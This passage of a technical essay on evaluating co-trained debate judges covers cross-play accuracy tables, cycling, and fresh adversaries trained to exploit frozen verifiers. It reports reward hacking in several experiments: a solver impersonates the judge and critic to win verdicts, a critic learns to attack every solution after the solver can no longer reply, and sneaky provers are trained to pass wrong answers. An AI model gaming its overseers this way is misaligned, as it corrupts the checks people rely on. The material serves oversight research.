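A biologist who looked only one-eighth of a cycle in each direction would find 50%, 56% and 59%, which looks like an arms race. Shifts of half a cycle give the water-flea pattern, with contemporary parasites doing best. Shifts of a whole cycle give 56% every time, as if nothing had evolved. So Gandon and colleagues recommend measuring over relatively long periods.

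They also describe a case in one patient with chronic hepatitis C. Blood plasma taken in 1990 neutralised neither the virus from 1977, when the infection began, nor the virus from 1990. Plasma taken a year later neutralised the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one. A co-trained judge might similarly learn to handle recent debaters while remaining vulnerable to older ones, and its accuracy on recent debates wouldn't reveal this.

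Developers can get a time-shift curve from an accuracy table by averaging along the diagonals. For a shift of D checkpoints, they average A(i, i + D) over all the judges i for which that debater exists. If the judge and the debater are in an arms race, accuracy should fall steadily as the debaters come from further in the judge's future. If they are cycling, it should fall and then rise again. The false-positive rate is a safer measure than accuracy, because later solvers may get more answers right. The ends of the curve are less certain than the middle because they average fewer cells. With ten checkpoints, ten cells have a shift of zero, but only one has a shift of nine.

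### What changes when the player is a judge

In the robot experiments, a cell records only who won. If a predator wins a whole row of contests, it may be good or its prey may all be poor, and there is no measure outside the game to show which. Researchers therefore sometimes add a fixed point of comparison. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, describes poker experiments in which Noble and Watson included hand-written strategies that never changed. These strategies weren't optimal, but they provided a constant standard for measuring the evolving players.

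A judge's progress is easier to measure when its questions have known answers, because 90% accuracy is meaningful on its own. Without labels, each cell in the table records only who persuaded whom, which is as hard to interpret as a win rate. An unlabelled table can still contain bands or blocks, since a judge that returns to its old habits will also repeat its old verdicts. The table can therefore provide evidence of cycling, but it can't show that a judge has become more accurate.

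The truth also changes how we should interpret cycles. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that when no single strategy works against all opponents, as in rock–paper–scissors, cycling between strategies that are easy to switch may be the best a population can do. But a judge can check for both arithmetic slips and invented theorems, and a judge that does so beats one that checks for only one of them, whatever the debater does. If a judge keeps losing one skill as it gains the other, it is probably forgetting, unless it has too little capacity or time for both checks. Mixing some old transcripts into its training is a natural remedy, though judging by the robot experiments, too many could make it slow to learn the debater's latest tricks.

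### Choosing which checkpoints to pair

The number of pairings between judge and debater checkpoints grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. A run with 100 checkpoints has 10,000 pairings, and testing each on 500 questions requires 5 million verdicts. Unless the judge takes part in the debates, every judge checkpoint can read the same transcripts, so the debaters need to produce only 50,000.

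The simplest way to reduce the number of verdicts is to use fewer checkpoints. Keeping every tenth one reduces the table to 10 × 10 and the verdicts to 50,000, a hundredth of the original number. Miconi and Channon made the same tenfold cut, from 500 generations to 50. They argue that their tables then required less computation and were also easier to read, because the cut removed short-lived changes and left the long-term trends.

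Another option is a sliding window, which pairs each new checkpoint only with recent ones. Bader-Natal and Pollack count 2bn − b² pairings for a window of b checkpoints in a run of n, which comes to 1,900 for a window of 10 in a run of 100. They warn that the window size can drastically change the conclusion, and illustrate this by analysing one simulation with two different windows.

Both shortcuts can miss a cycle. In Cartlidge and Bullock's first simulation, a cycle took about 40 generations, so a ten-generation window would cover a quarter of it and could easily make it look like progress. Sampling every 40 generations would also be misleading, because each saved player would be at roughly the same point in the cycle as the one before, and the populations would seem not to change.

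Developers don't know in advance whether there is a cycle or how long it is, so it makes sense to combine close and distant pairings, for example by testing each selected judge on debaters 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints away in both directions. If the results suggest a cycle, developers can test more pairings around it, provided they kept the checkpoints in between.

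## Measurements from debate training runs

Most experiments that train language models to debate keep the judge frozen. This makes their results easier to interpret, but it means there are almost no measurements of debate when the judge is trained alongside the debaters.

### Two early experiments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an exception. The debater, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, read a long passage and argued for each of two answers to a question about it. The judge, also built from Claude 2, saw the question and both arguments but not the passage, and a script marked which quotations came from the passage. The judge trained on the correct answers in parallel with the debater, so it kept learning from current arguments. A research agenda quoted in the update had instead proposed training the judge with "a fixed population of debaters".

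In earlier trials without judge training, the debater picked up stock phrases that swayed the judge. It would open the case for the wrong answer by conceding that the right one looks correct at first glance. Training the judge as well solved this problem.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of reading task with a frozen judge. They first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human judgments of older debates, mainly to improve the calibration of its probabilities. They then kept it fixed while Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, learned to debate, so the judge never trained on transcripts from these debaters.

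To rank the debaters, Arnesen and colleagues had every checkpoint debate every other, twice on each question with the sides swapped. They converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Based on these scores, the debater from the start of this training would win 31% of debates against an average checkpoint, and the final one would win 67%. When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on the final debater's debates than on the first one's.

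That 4-point rise is a change along one row of the accuracy table, so it must come from the debaters. Its size is less certain than the paper's p-value of less than one in a million suggests. The test set had 433 questions, and 4 points is about 17 of them. Even if the judge had changed its answer on only those 17 questions, each time from wrong to right, the p-value would not be that small, so the test must count several debates per question or several checkpoints. These add less information than new questions would, as with repeated attempts at one maths problem.

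The paper also compares debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultants more persuasive too, but the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. The high correlation for debate doesn't show that either judge was right.

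The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, which plausibly helps a judge that can't read it. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge did just as well on one-round debates, where neither side could answer the other.

In both experiments the researchers assigned the answers, so only the judge could become more accurate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, by one of Arnesen's co-authors, describes this as a gap because the supervisor gets more answers right, whereas the aim is to train a model that does.

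### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family as both solver and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out maths problems when it tried them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one.

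Some runs trained only the solver on the judge's verdicts, and others added the critic. Another run replaced the judge with the answer key to give a rough upper limit.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge, solver alone | 0.726 |
| Frozen judge, solver and critic | 0.747 |
| Answer key | 0.773 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solver-only runs and the answer-key run, a gain of only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled three solver-only runs and four debate runs that differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, and they had only one answer-key run.

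The results after the peak seem more important. With the solver alone, accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth both fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the correlation lasted much longer. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful than one that peaks briefly.

The transcripts give some idea of how a frozen judge can get so much worse. The lone solver began inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

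Only held-out answers showed that the lone solver was getting worse. Its reward on held-out problems stayed fairly close to its reward on training problems, much closer than in the answer-key run, so a developer who checked only whether reward carried over to new problems would have been reassured. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because a trick that works on the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

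Kenton and colleagues also tried a deliberately weakened judge, with no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response, and it deteriorated faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critique helped more. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's correlation with the truth fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with a critique alone, though from a lower starting point, and the solver became nearly as accurate. They take this as a hint that the speed of a judge's decline may matter more than its level. If so, plotting the judge's performance over the whole run would show something useful that a single before-and-after comparison leaves out.

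Training did not make the critic honest. Under one prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker" instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for votes against the solver. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, when it mixed real objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They consider the critic's honesty secondary because they would keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. The critic's behavior still matters for measuring the judge, because the steady correlation depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words as well as on debate.

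### Reading the cross-play heatmap

A steady win rate can hide when the solver and the critic stopped learning. To find out, Kenton and colleagues used checkpoints from a debate run with a 100-word limit. They paired each solver with the critic from the same point in training, and with the critics from 5% of the run earlier and later.

They present the results as a heatmap. Each column is a solver checkpoint, each row is a critic checkpoint, and the colour shows how often the solver wins. A small piece of such a heatmap might look like this (the numbers are invented):

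| | Solver at 10% | Solver at 15% | Solver at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 10% | .60 | .64 | not played |
| Critic at 15% | .56 | .60 | .64 |
| Critic at 20% | not played | .56 | .60 |

The solver wins 60% of the time in every cell on the diagonal. Later solvers win more often against the same critic (along each row), and the same solver wins less often against later critics (down each column). So both are improving, at least against opponents from about the same time.

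In the real heatmap, the solver's win rate rose along the rows until about 40% of the way through training, and decreased down the columns until about 25%. After those points the patterns were inconsistent, so the solver had probably stopped improving at around 40% and the critic at around 25%. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

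Because the same frozen judge ruled on every pairing, the changes must come from the solver and the critic. The accuracy curve shows that the solver's answers improved over the same period, so its rising win rate is unlikely to be due entirely to more convincing mistakes. There is no equivalent check for the critic, which may have found more real errors or may have become better at pressuring the judge.

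The narrow window limits what the heatmap can show about cycles. If developers saved 21 checkpoints, one for every 5% of a run, the window would cover 61 of the 441 possible pairings. Within it, a cycle can look like progress, as it did for Anna and Ben. The solver's gains up to 40% could in principle be part of a long cycle, in which the solver at 40% would lose to a critic from the start of the run. The rise in accuracy makes this less likely, but it doesn't rule out a cycle in how the solver defends its wrong answers.

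The later part of the heatmap is better evidence. If the solver and critic were cycling, they would keep adapting to each other, so each new solver should keep doing better against the current critic. Those gains faded, which counts against a strong cycle of almost any length in the second half of training.

A weak, slow cycle could still have gone undetected. Suppose that, against one fixed critic, the solver's win rate rises and falls smoothly by 10 points over a cycle lasting 60% of the run. The win rates of solvers 5% of the run apart would then differ by at most 2.6 points, which sampling noise could easily hide. A cycle lasting exactly 5% of the run could also go undetected, because every checkpoint would fall at the same stage of the cycle.

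Developers could settle most of this with eight more pairings: the final solver with the critics from 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, and the final critic with the solvers from those same points. They could reuse the solvers' saved solutions, but each critic would have to write new critiques, because a critique responds to a particular solution. If an early critic beat the final solver more often than it beat the solvers from its own point in the run, the solver would have lost a skill.

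### A judge that rejects right answers

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, and their judge failed in the opposite direction. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both solver and critic on competition maths problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the frozen judge. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training, and with this judge it rose further in debate than when the solver trained alone. But when the critic spoke twice, the judge's own accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the frozen judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

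The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language. It had also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and then attack the solution in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can learn even from a judge that rejects its correct answers. This is probably because the training algorithm compared the reward for each attempt with the average over the solver's eight attempts at the same problem. A judge that is far too harsh on correct solutions can therefore still teach the solver something, provided it is even harsher on wrong ones.

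Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones at the start, and 30% and 5% at the end. Suppose also that the share of right solutions rises from 80% to 90%. The judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 36.5%, which is worse than a coin toss. Yet a right solution still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.50 at the start. The signal is half as strong but points the same way. (These numbers are invented, and the experiment used only one random seed, so neither should carry much weight.)

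Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the problems in Wells and colleagues' dataset, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Critique length is another plausible reason, given what happened in Kenton and colleagues' own runs when the critic had no word limit. But the two experiments used different models, problems and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

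### Frozen judges as controls

Both judges were frozen, yet one began accepting more incorrect solutions and the other began rejecting more correct ones. The debaters alone can therefore cause either decline, though a developer who saw one in a co-trained judge might attribute it to the judge's training.

A stable measurement is just as easy to misread. In Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, the judge's correlation with the truth held fairly steady while the solver improved. The judge stayed the same, and the critic and the word limit kept the solver from exploiting it. Had the judge been training, the same result would have looked like the judge improving along with the solver.

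These are only loose controls. Running the same experiment with a frozen judge and again with a co-trained one would show whether training the judge helped the system as a whole. But the debaters in the two runs would diverge, so comparing the judges themselves would still require both to rule on the same debates.

### What a co-trained run would need

With a judge in training, Kenton and colleagues' experiment would have three changing parts: the solver, the critic and the judge. Taking an early and a late checkpoint of each gives eight combinations. On 500 problems, the two solvers write 1,000 solutions. Each critic responds to every solution, giving 2,000 critiques, and each judge rules on every resulting debate, giving 4,000 verdicts. At eight votes per verdict, the judges produce 32,000 responses. The whole evaluation probably takes much less compute than the training run.

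The most important comparison, the basic accuracy table, needs only the saved debates from the beginning and end of the run. Pairing solvers and critics from different points in the run helps explain how much of the change in accuracy comes from the debaters, and why. For example, the late judge might do worse on the late debates because the solver hides its errors better or because the critic raises more false alarms. Pairing the late solver with the early critic helps distinguish these two causes.

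The heatmap would also need the same judge for every pairing. If each pairing used the judge from the solver's own checkpoint, the judge would change along every row with the solver, and a rising win rate might only mean that the judge had become more lenient. Repeating the heatmap with a second judge would show whether the pattern depends on the judge. The two judges could be, for example, the first and last checkpoints. Each cell should also record the judge's accuracy, separately for right and wrong solutions.

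Kenton and colleagues trained one judge in a side experiment. They froze the solver and trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, rewarding it for matching the answer key. It learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems, but improved only slowly when rewarded instead for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. So a judge could learn on this task, but this one learned from a solver that couldn't adapt to it.

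### What co-trained runs have reported

The write-up *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares frozen and trained judges in an extended version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and has to pick the image's class from ten options. The players search for the choice of cells that works best against the current judge, rather than learning.

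On a set of clothing pictures, altered so that simple statistics don't give away the class, a lone player facing a frozen judge named the right class 50.6% of the time, and the first player in a two-turn debate 73.3%. With judges trained on the plays they were facing, the figures were 75.5% and 75.4%, so debate no longer had an advantage. (The comparison is not exact. The trained judges could see the player's claimed class, and the players searched far fewer options.)

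Each trained judge faced only plays chosen against itself, so these results fill only the diagonal of the table. The rest of the table would be unusually easy to produce. The players have no weights to save, so an old judge is enough to recreate its opponents, and any other judge could then rule on the same plays.

The write-up also mentions a failed design in which the judge learned to say whether the player's claimed class was correct. The judge's training loss fell steadily, but the share of correct claims dropped to about 10% for most of the judges, no better than guessing among ten classes. At that point a judge could be right about 90% of the time by rejecting every claim, even though the system was useless.

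Guan and Hou (2026) trained both sides of a different kind of debate in *When Debate Fails*. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, an estimator acting as the judge gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to break down further. The estimator trained at every step on labels from larger language models, while the prover trained at every fifth step. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend.

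The two sides probably weren't improving in step, though that could also produce a flat line like this one. Guan and Hou also tracked how far the prover's behaviour had moved from the original model's, and it had hardly moved. The estimator was facing nearly the same opponent throughout and still didn't improve. Tracking this distance takes little effort and would be worth doing in any co-trained run, though a large distance shows only that the debater has changed, not that it has become harder to judge.

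Guan and Hou also found a flaw in their scoring. In a comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The scoring counted these failures as an error of zero, which is a perfect score, so a judge that broke the format more often would have seemed to improve.

No published run with a co-trained debate judge appears to include a full table that pairs each judge checkpoint with each debater checkpoint and scores the judge's decisions using known answers. Anthropic's 2023 run comes closest. Radhakrishnan tested three judge checkpoints on 500 held-out questions. The update on that run also reports on a "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw the arguments.

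| Training step | Judge's accuracy | Blind judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge is the average of a row of the accuracy table, taken over debaters of different strengths. The judge gained 4.6 points on this average, and a change in the mix of debaters can't explain that, though it could explain a gain on the diagonal. The blind judge gained nothing, so the other judge apparently learned to use the arguments better rather than to guess answers from the wording of the questions.

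There are two reasons for caution. Some debaters wrote several arguments and submitted the one that the judge ruling on the debate found most convincing, so different judge checkpoints may have read different arguments from the same debater. The sample is also small. If each checkpoint had ruled on one debate for each of 500 separate questions, the margin of error on the gain would be about 5.3 points, which is larger than the gain. Using the same questions for every checkpoint and averaging over several debaters should reduce that margin, but the update doesn't report a margin of error.

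The averages also can't show whether the judge gained most on the newest or the oldest debaters. The update includes a graph of each judge checkpoint's accuracy against debater strength, in which Radhakrishnan saw no strong trend. A second graph shows that accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater was stronger, and that the final judge handled this notably better than the earlier ones. The numbers behind the first graph, labelled by checkpoint, would be enough to calculate the judge part, the debater part and the interaction for a real co-trained run.

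## Training fresh adversaries against each judge

Even a judge that does best against every saved debater may have a weakness that none of them found.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to protect KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, against attackers that play badly in general but have learned to beat it. Over nine rounds, the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The cross-play results looked like steady progress on both sides, and the final defender beat all eight earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the final defender. The new attacker won 81% of its games against the final defender. The defence still had some value, because the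 new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as much before each move.

The saved attackers had learned to beat earlier defenders, while the new attacker trained only against the finished defender. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, makes the similar point that published agreement rates usually come from verifiers that nobody had yet tried to exploit.

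### Freezing one judge and attacking it

In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a fixed player does against the strongest possible opponent. Nobody can calculate it exactly in large games, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate it by freezing one player and training an opponent only to beat that player. Because that player never changes, standard reinforcement learning methods can train the opponent.

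Developers can do the same with a judge:

1. Freeze judge checkpoint i, including its instructions.
2. Start from a model that hasn't trained against any judge from the run.
3. Train it for a fixed number of steps, rewarding wrong answers that judge i accepts.
4. At regular intervals, measure on held-out questions how often the judge accepts the adversary's wrong answers.
5. Repeat with other random seeds, then with other judge checkpoints.

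The adversary is for testing only. If developers train the judge on its outputs, they need a new adversary for the next test.

A strong debater can't replace an adversary trained to exploit the judge. In a miniature form of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly optimal player won only 30% of what a dedicated exploiter could have won against the same weak opponent.

The result can be the judge's accuracy when the budget runs out, or the number of steps until the adversary succeeds, for example until the judge accepts half of the adversary's wrong answers. The second number is useful because it shows how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a chess player with one obscure weakness and a player who always resigns. Both are equally exploitable, since the right opponent always beats them, but the first player's weakness takes much longer to find. *Beyond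 Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to successive checkpoints of a program that plays Liar's Poker, and reports that the adversary's winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against the more advanced checkpoints.

If the adversary gives only wrong answers, a judge that rejects everything has 100% accuracy. The result therefore also has to include how often the same judge accepts an honest solver's correct solutions.

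Nor do these results fit into the split between a judge part and a debater part, because each judge meets a different adversary.

### Budgets, starting points and seeds

If one judge's adversary trains for 1,000 steps and another's trains for 4,000, we can learn little about the judges by comparing the results. The same is true if developers tune the attack's settings on the early judge and reuse them on the late one.

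In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to test judges on equal terms. They trained a small language model to explain the decisions of automated access rules, a task where they could calculate exactly how good each explanation was. They trained the model from the same starting point for 150 steps against each of several fixed verifiers, and rewarded it for high verifier scores, not for being wrong. With one flawed verifier, the score the verifier gave ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact verifier, the true score rose to an average of 0.871 over two seeds.

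When the comparison was repeated with other models and training set-ups, the flawed verifier did damage in all ten cases, but the size of the damage varied and exceeded two standard errors in only seven. A fresh-adversary test is probably better at ranking judges within one set-up than at giving a number that holds in other set-ups.

An adversary's starting point can determine whether it succeeds. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) trained exploiters against fixed programs for the board game Diplomacy, and reports that starting the exploiter as a copy of the fixed program was critical for stable training. For judges, a common base model is a fairer starting point than the run's last debater, even if it needs more training steps, because the last debater has already adapted to the late judges but not to the early ones.

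Luck matters too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, cite a study in which five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed into outputs that it wrongly accepted. If each attack succeeds with probability q, the chance that k independent attacks all fail is:

(1 − q)^k

If each attack has a probability q = 0.5 of finding the weakness, five independent attacks all miss it about 3% of the time. If q is 0.1, all five miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 attacks to bring that below 5%.

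Here are invented results for five seeds with a budget of 4,000 steps:

| Seed | Steps to fool the early judge | Steps to fool the late judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 900 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 700 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 900 | more than 4,000 |
| 5 | more than 4,000 | more than 4,000 |

The median rises from 700 to 2,200 steps and the fastest success from 400 to 900, so the late judge looks harder to fool. A developer who ran only seed 5 would have seen no difference. Nobody knows how long the unfinished runs would have taken, which rules out an average but not the median or the minimum. The minimum matters most to anyone worried about a determined attacker.

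Training fresh adversaries takes much more compute than cross-play. With five seeds per judge, testing ten checkpoints takes 50 training runs. Testing only the first, middle and last checkpoints reduces that to 15.

### When the adversary finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the judge has a weakness, so the trained adversary gives a lower bound on the judge's exploitability in the game-theoretic sense. If the attack fails, the judge may still have weaknesses that a different search or a larger budget would find.

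Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is by attacking simple poker players whose exact exploitability they knew. Against a player that always calls, their adversary won 69% of the maximum possible winnings, while an older method built specially for poker won 99%. Against a player that moves at random, their adversary won 99% and the older method 65%. So a judge that withstands one kind of adversary may be easy for another to exploit. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore trains three exploiters with different algorithms and reports the best result. This reduces the underestimate, but the result is still a lower bound.

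An adversary can fail because it never wins during training and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspect this happened in chess, where they could exploit a program trained for 50,000 steps but not one trained for 100,000 or more.

An adversary may also learn little because the judge is too generous. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one verifier that checked the decision but ignored the reasons given for it. It did no better than chance at picking the better of two explanations. But it gave almost every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal, and the true score fell only to 0.714. This verifier would rank above the one described earlier if judges were ranked by the damage they allowed, although it was much worse at telling good explanations from bad.

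The Go experiment produced a similarly misleading result. The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them. But the final attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the last one and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck during training.

One precaution is to run the same attack on a judge with a known weakness. If the adversary can't find that weakness within the budget, its failure against the latest judge is very little evidence that the latest judge is robust.

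An adversary's successes also need checking. Timbers and colleagues' Go adversary beat a strong program by exploiting how computers score a finished board, and human players would have counted those games as wins for the program. With a judge, false successes are likely to come from errors in the answer key. If the adversary is rewarded whenever the judge accepts an answer that the key marks wrong, it will also be rewarded when the answer is right and the key is mistaken, and training will push it towards such answers.

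Prompting a model to deceive takes much less compute than training one to do so. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a model instructed to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions persuaded a smaller verifier in 12 of 198 attempts. When told to be more strategic, it succeeded in 18. According to the paper, these rates cover two particular strategies and don't bound how often an adaptive adversary could succeed.

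### OpenAI's prover–verifier game

The clearest use of fresh adversaries on a retrained judge is in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues wanted a large model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that weaker models and people could check. They call the debater a prover and the judge a verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was much smaller.

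The prover's prompt randomly assigned it one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (the paper's "completeness") and reject every incorrect solution from any sneaky prover (its "soundness").

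In each round of training, the verifier first learned from solutions labelled with the answer key. These came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each. The prover then trained against the fixed verifier. The two models used separate halves of the training questions, so the verifier never scored the prover on a question the verifier had trained on.

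Both models went back to their original weights at the start of each round. Only the mixture of solutions in the verifier's training data changed, while the number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stayed the same, so a later verifier couldn't be better just because it had trained for longer. This design is unusually clean, but it doesn't quite match a judge that trains continuously. Such a judge can forget how to catch old tricks, whereas each of these verifiers started afresh and trained on examples from every earlier round.

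### Three attacks on each verifier

During training, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each round to produce wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing. But the sneaky and helpful provers were the same model with different prompts, so the helpful role might have been holding the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate, sneaky-only provers against the verifiers from five rounds. They used three kinds:

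| Adversary | What earned reward | When the attack counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward as in training | Wrong solutions with above-average verifier scores | 95% of solutions wrong, and scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones |
| Wrongness first | The verifier's score, but only for wrong solutions | Same as above |
| Score only | The verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of solutions right |

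All three adversaries generally needed more steps to succeed as the rounds went on. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all three adversaries for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Two of the three could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

This is better evidence than a rising score in a training log, because each adversary trained against a fixed verifier. One complication is that in the first two tests, the adversary had to match the scores of the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. If later helpful provers wrote more convincing solutions, the target rose, and the attack would have taken longer even if the verifier was no harder to fool. The score-only test doesn't have this problem.

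Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of old and new solutions partly by checking whether robustness rose across rounds for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and the standard reward. A rise in that case is therefore partly a result of selection, and the other verifier sizes and adversaries provide more independent evidence.

A larger verifier helped only up to a point. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

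Progress also depended on the training reward. When the researchers trained the provers with the "wrongness first" reward, the steps to success fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developing different styles, which meant the verifier could learn to recognise who wrote a solution instead of checking the maths. A very small model could indeed tell the two provers apart throughout this training. Under the standard reward, it could do so easily by the end of the first round but barely at all in the last.

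In another variant, the prover was assigned no role and trained only to raise the verifier's score. The verifiers generally became harder for that kind of prover to fool, but only sometimes became more resistant to the other two adversaries. The results would have looked considerably better if Kirchner and colleagues had tested these verifiers only against the kind of adversary used in their training.

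### Best-of-n and the human judges

Kirchner and colleagues also measured the verifiers without a new adversary. They took n solutions to a problem from the helpful prover, half correct and half incorrect, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. This "balanced best-of-n" accuracy rose over the rounds.

Balancing right and wrong solutions keeps the prover's rising share of right answers from inflating the result. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so part of the rise could come from the prover writing more clearly. The problems may also have changed, because a problem counted only if the prover had produced enough right and wrong solutions to it. Having every verifier choose from the same saved solutions would separate improvement in the verifier from these other explanations.

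The human results make the clearer-prover explanation more plausible. In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions at random to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was right, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They received no feedback and worked for at most four hours, so they were close to a frozen judge, and the improvement must have come mostly from the solutions.

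By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, and many more of them were right. A prover trained only to get the right answer was even more accurate, but people found its solutions much harder to judge.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that the mistakes that fooled the small verifier were also hard for people to spot. This result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that it may be flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or learning could have hidden part of it.

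### The decoupled version

Training a prover to be both right and easy to check lowers its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid this loss by separating the two goals. A solver trains only to get right answers and is then frozen. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, keeping the same final answers. A "sneaky" translator is given the right answer and writes convincing arguments for a wrong one.

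The translator's accuracy was 56.9%, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong arguments in the second round than in the first, which the paper takes as a sign that the verifier had become more robust.

Two rounds give only one comparison. With one run of each, the second attack would be slower about half the time by chance, even if the verifier hadn't changed. The comparison also covers the easiest step, since the first verifier had seen only the output of untrained translators, while the second had also trained on arguments from a translator that had learned to fool the first. We would expect some improvement after a first encounter with real attacks, and it doesn't show that a third or fourth round would add more. In Kirchner and colleagues' less successful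 variant, progress reversed for several rounds before it resumed.

The sneaky translator was also part of the training rather than a separate test adversary, so the second verifier could be better prepared for this kind of opponent but no better prepared for others. Training several new adversaries against each of the two saved verifiers would be a much stronger test, and it would take fairly little compute because the verifier has only 1.5 billion parameters.

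### Opponents from independent runs

Debaters from separate training runs can substitute for fresh adversaries and require less extra training, because developers often repeat a run with different seeds anyway. Miconi and Channon used opponents from separate runs with their simulated creatures.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, running each of three methods five times. Their main method regularly tested robots against opponents they hadn't trained against and discarded robots that had improved only against their training opponents. The second method was a simplified version that chose opponents and ranked robots more crudely. The third was the ordinary method, which didn't filter robots this way.

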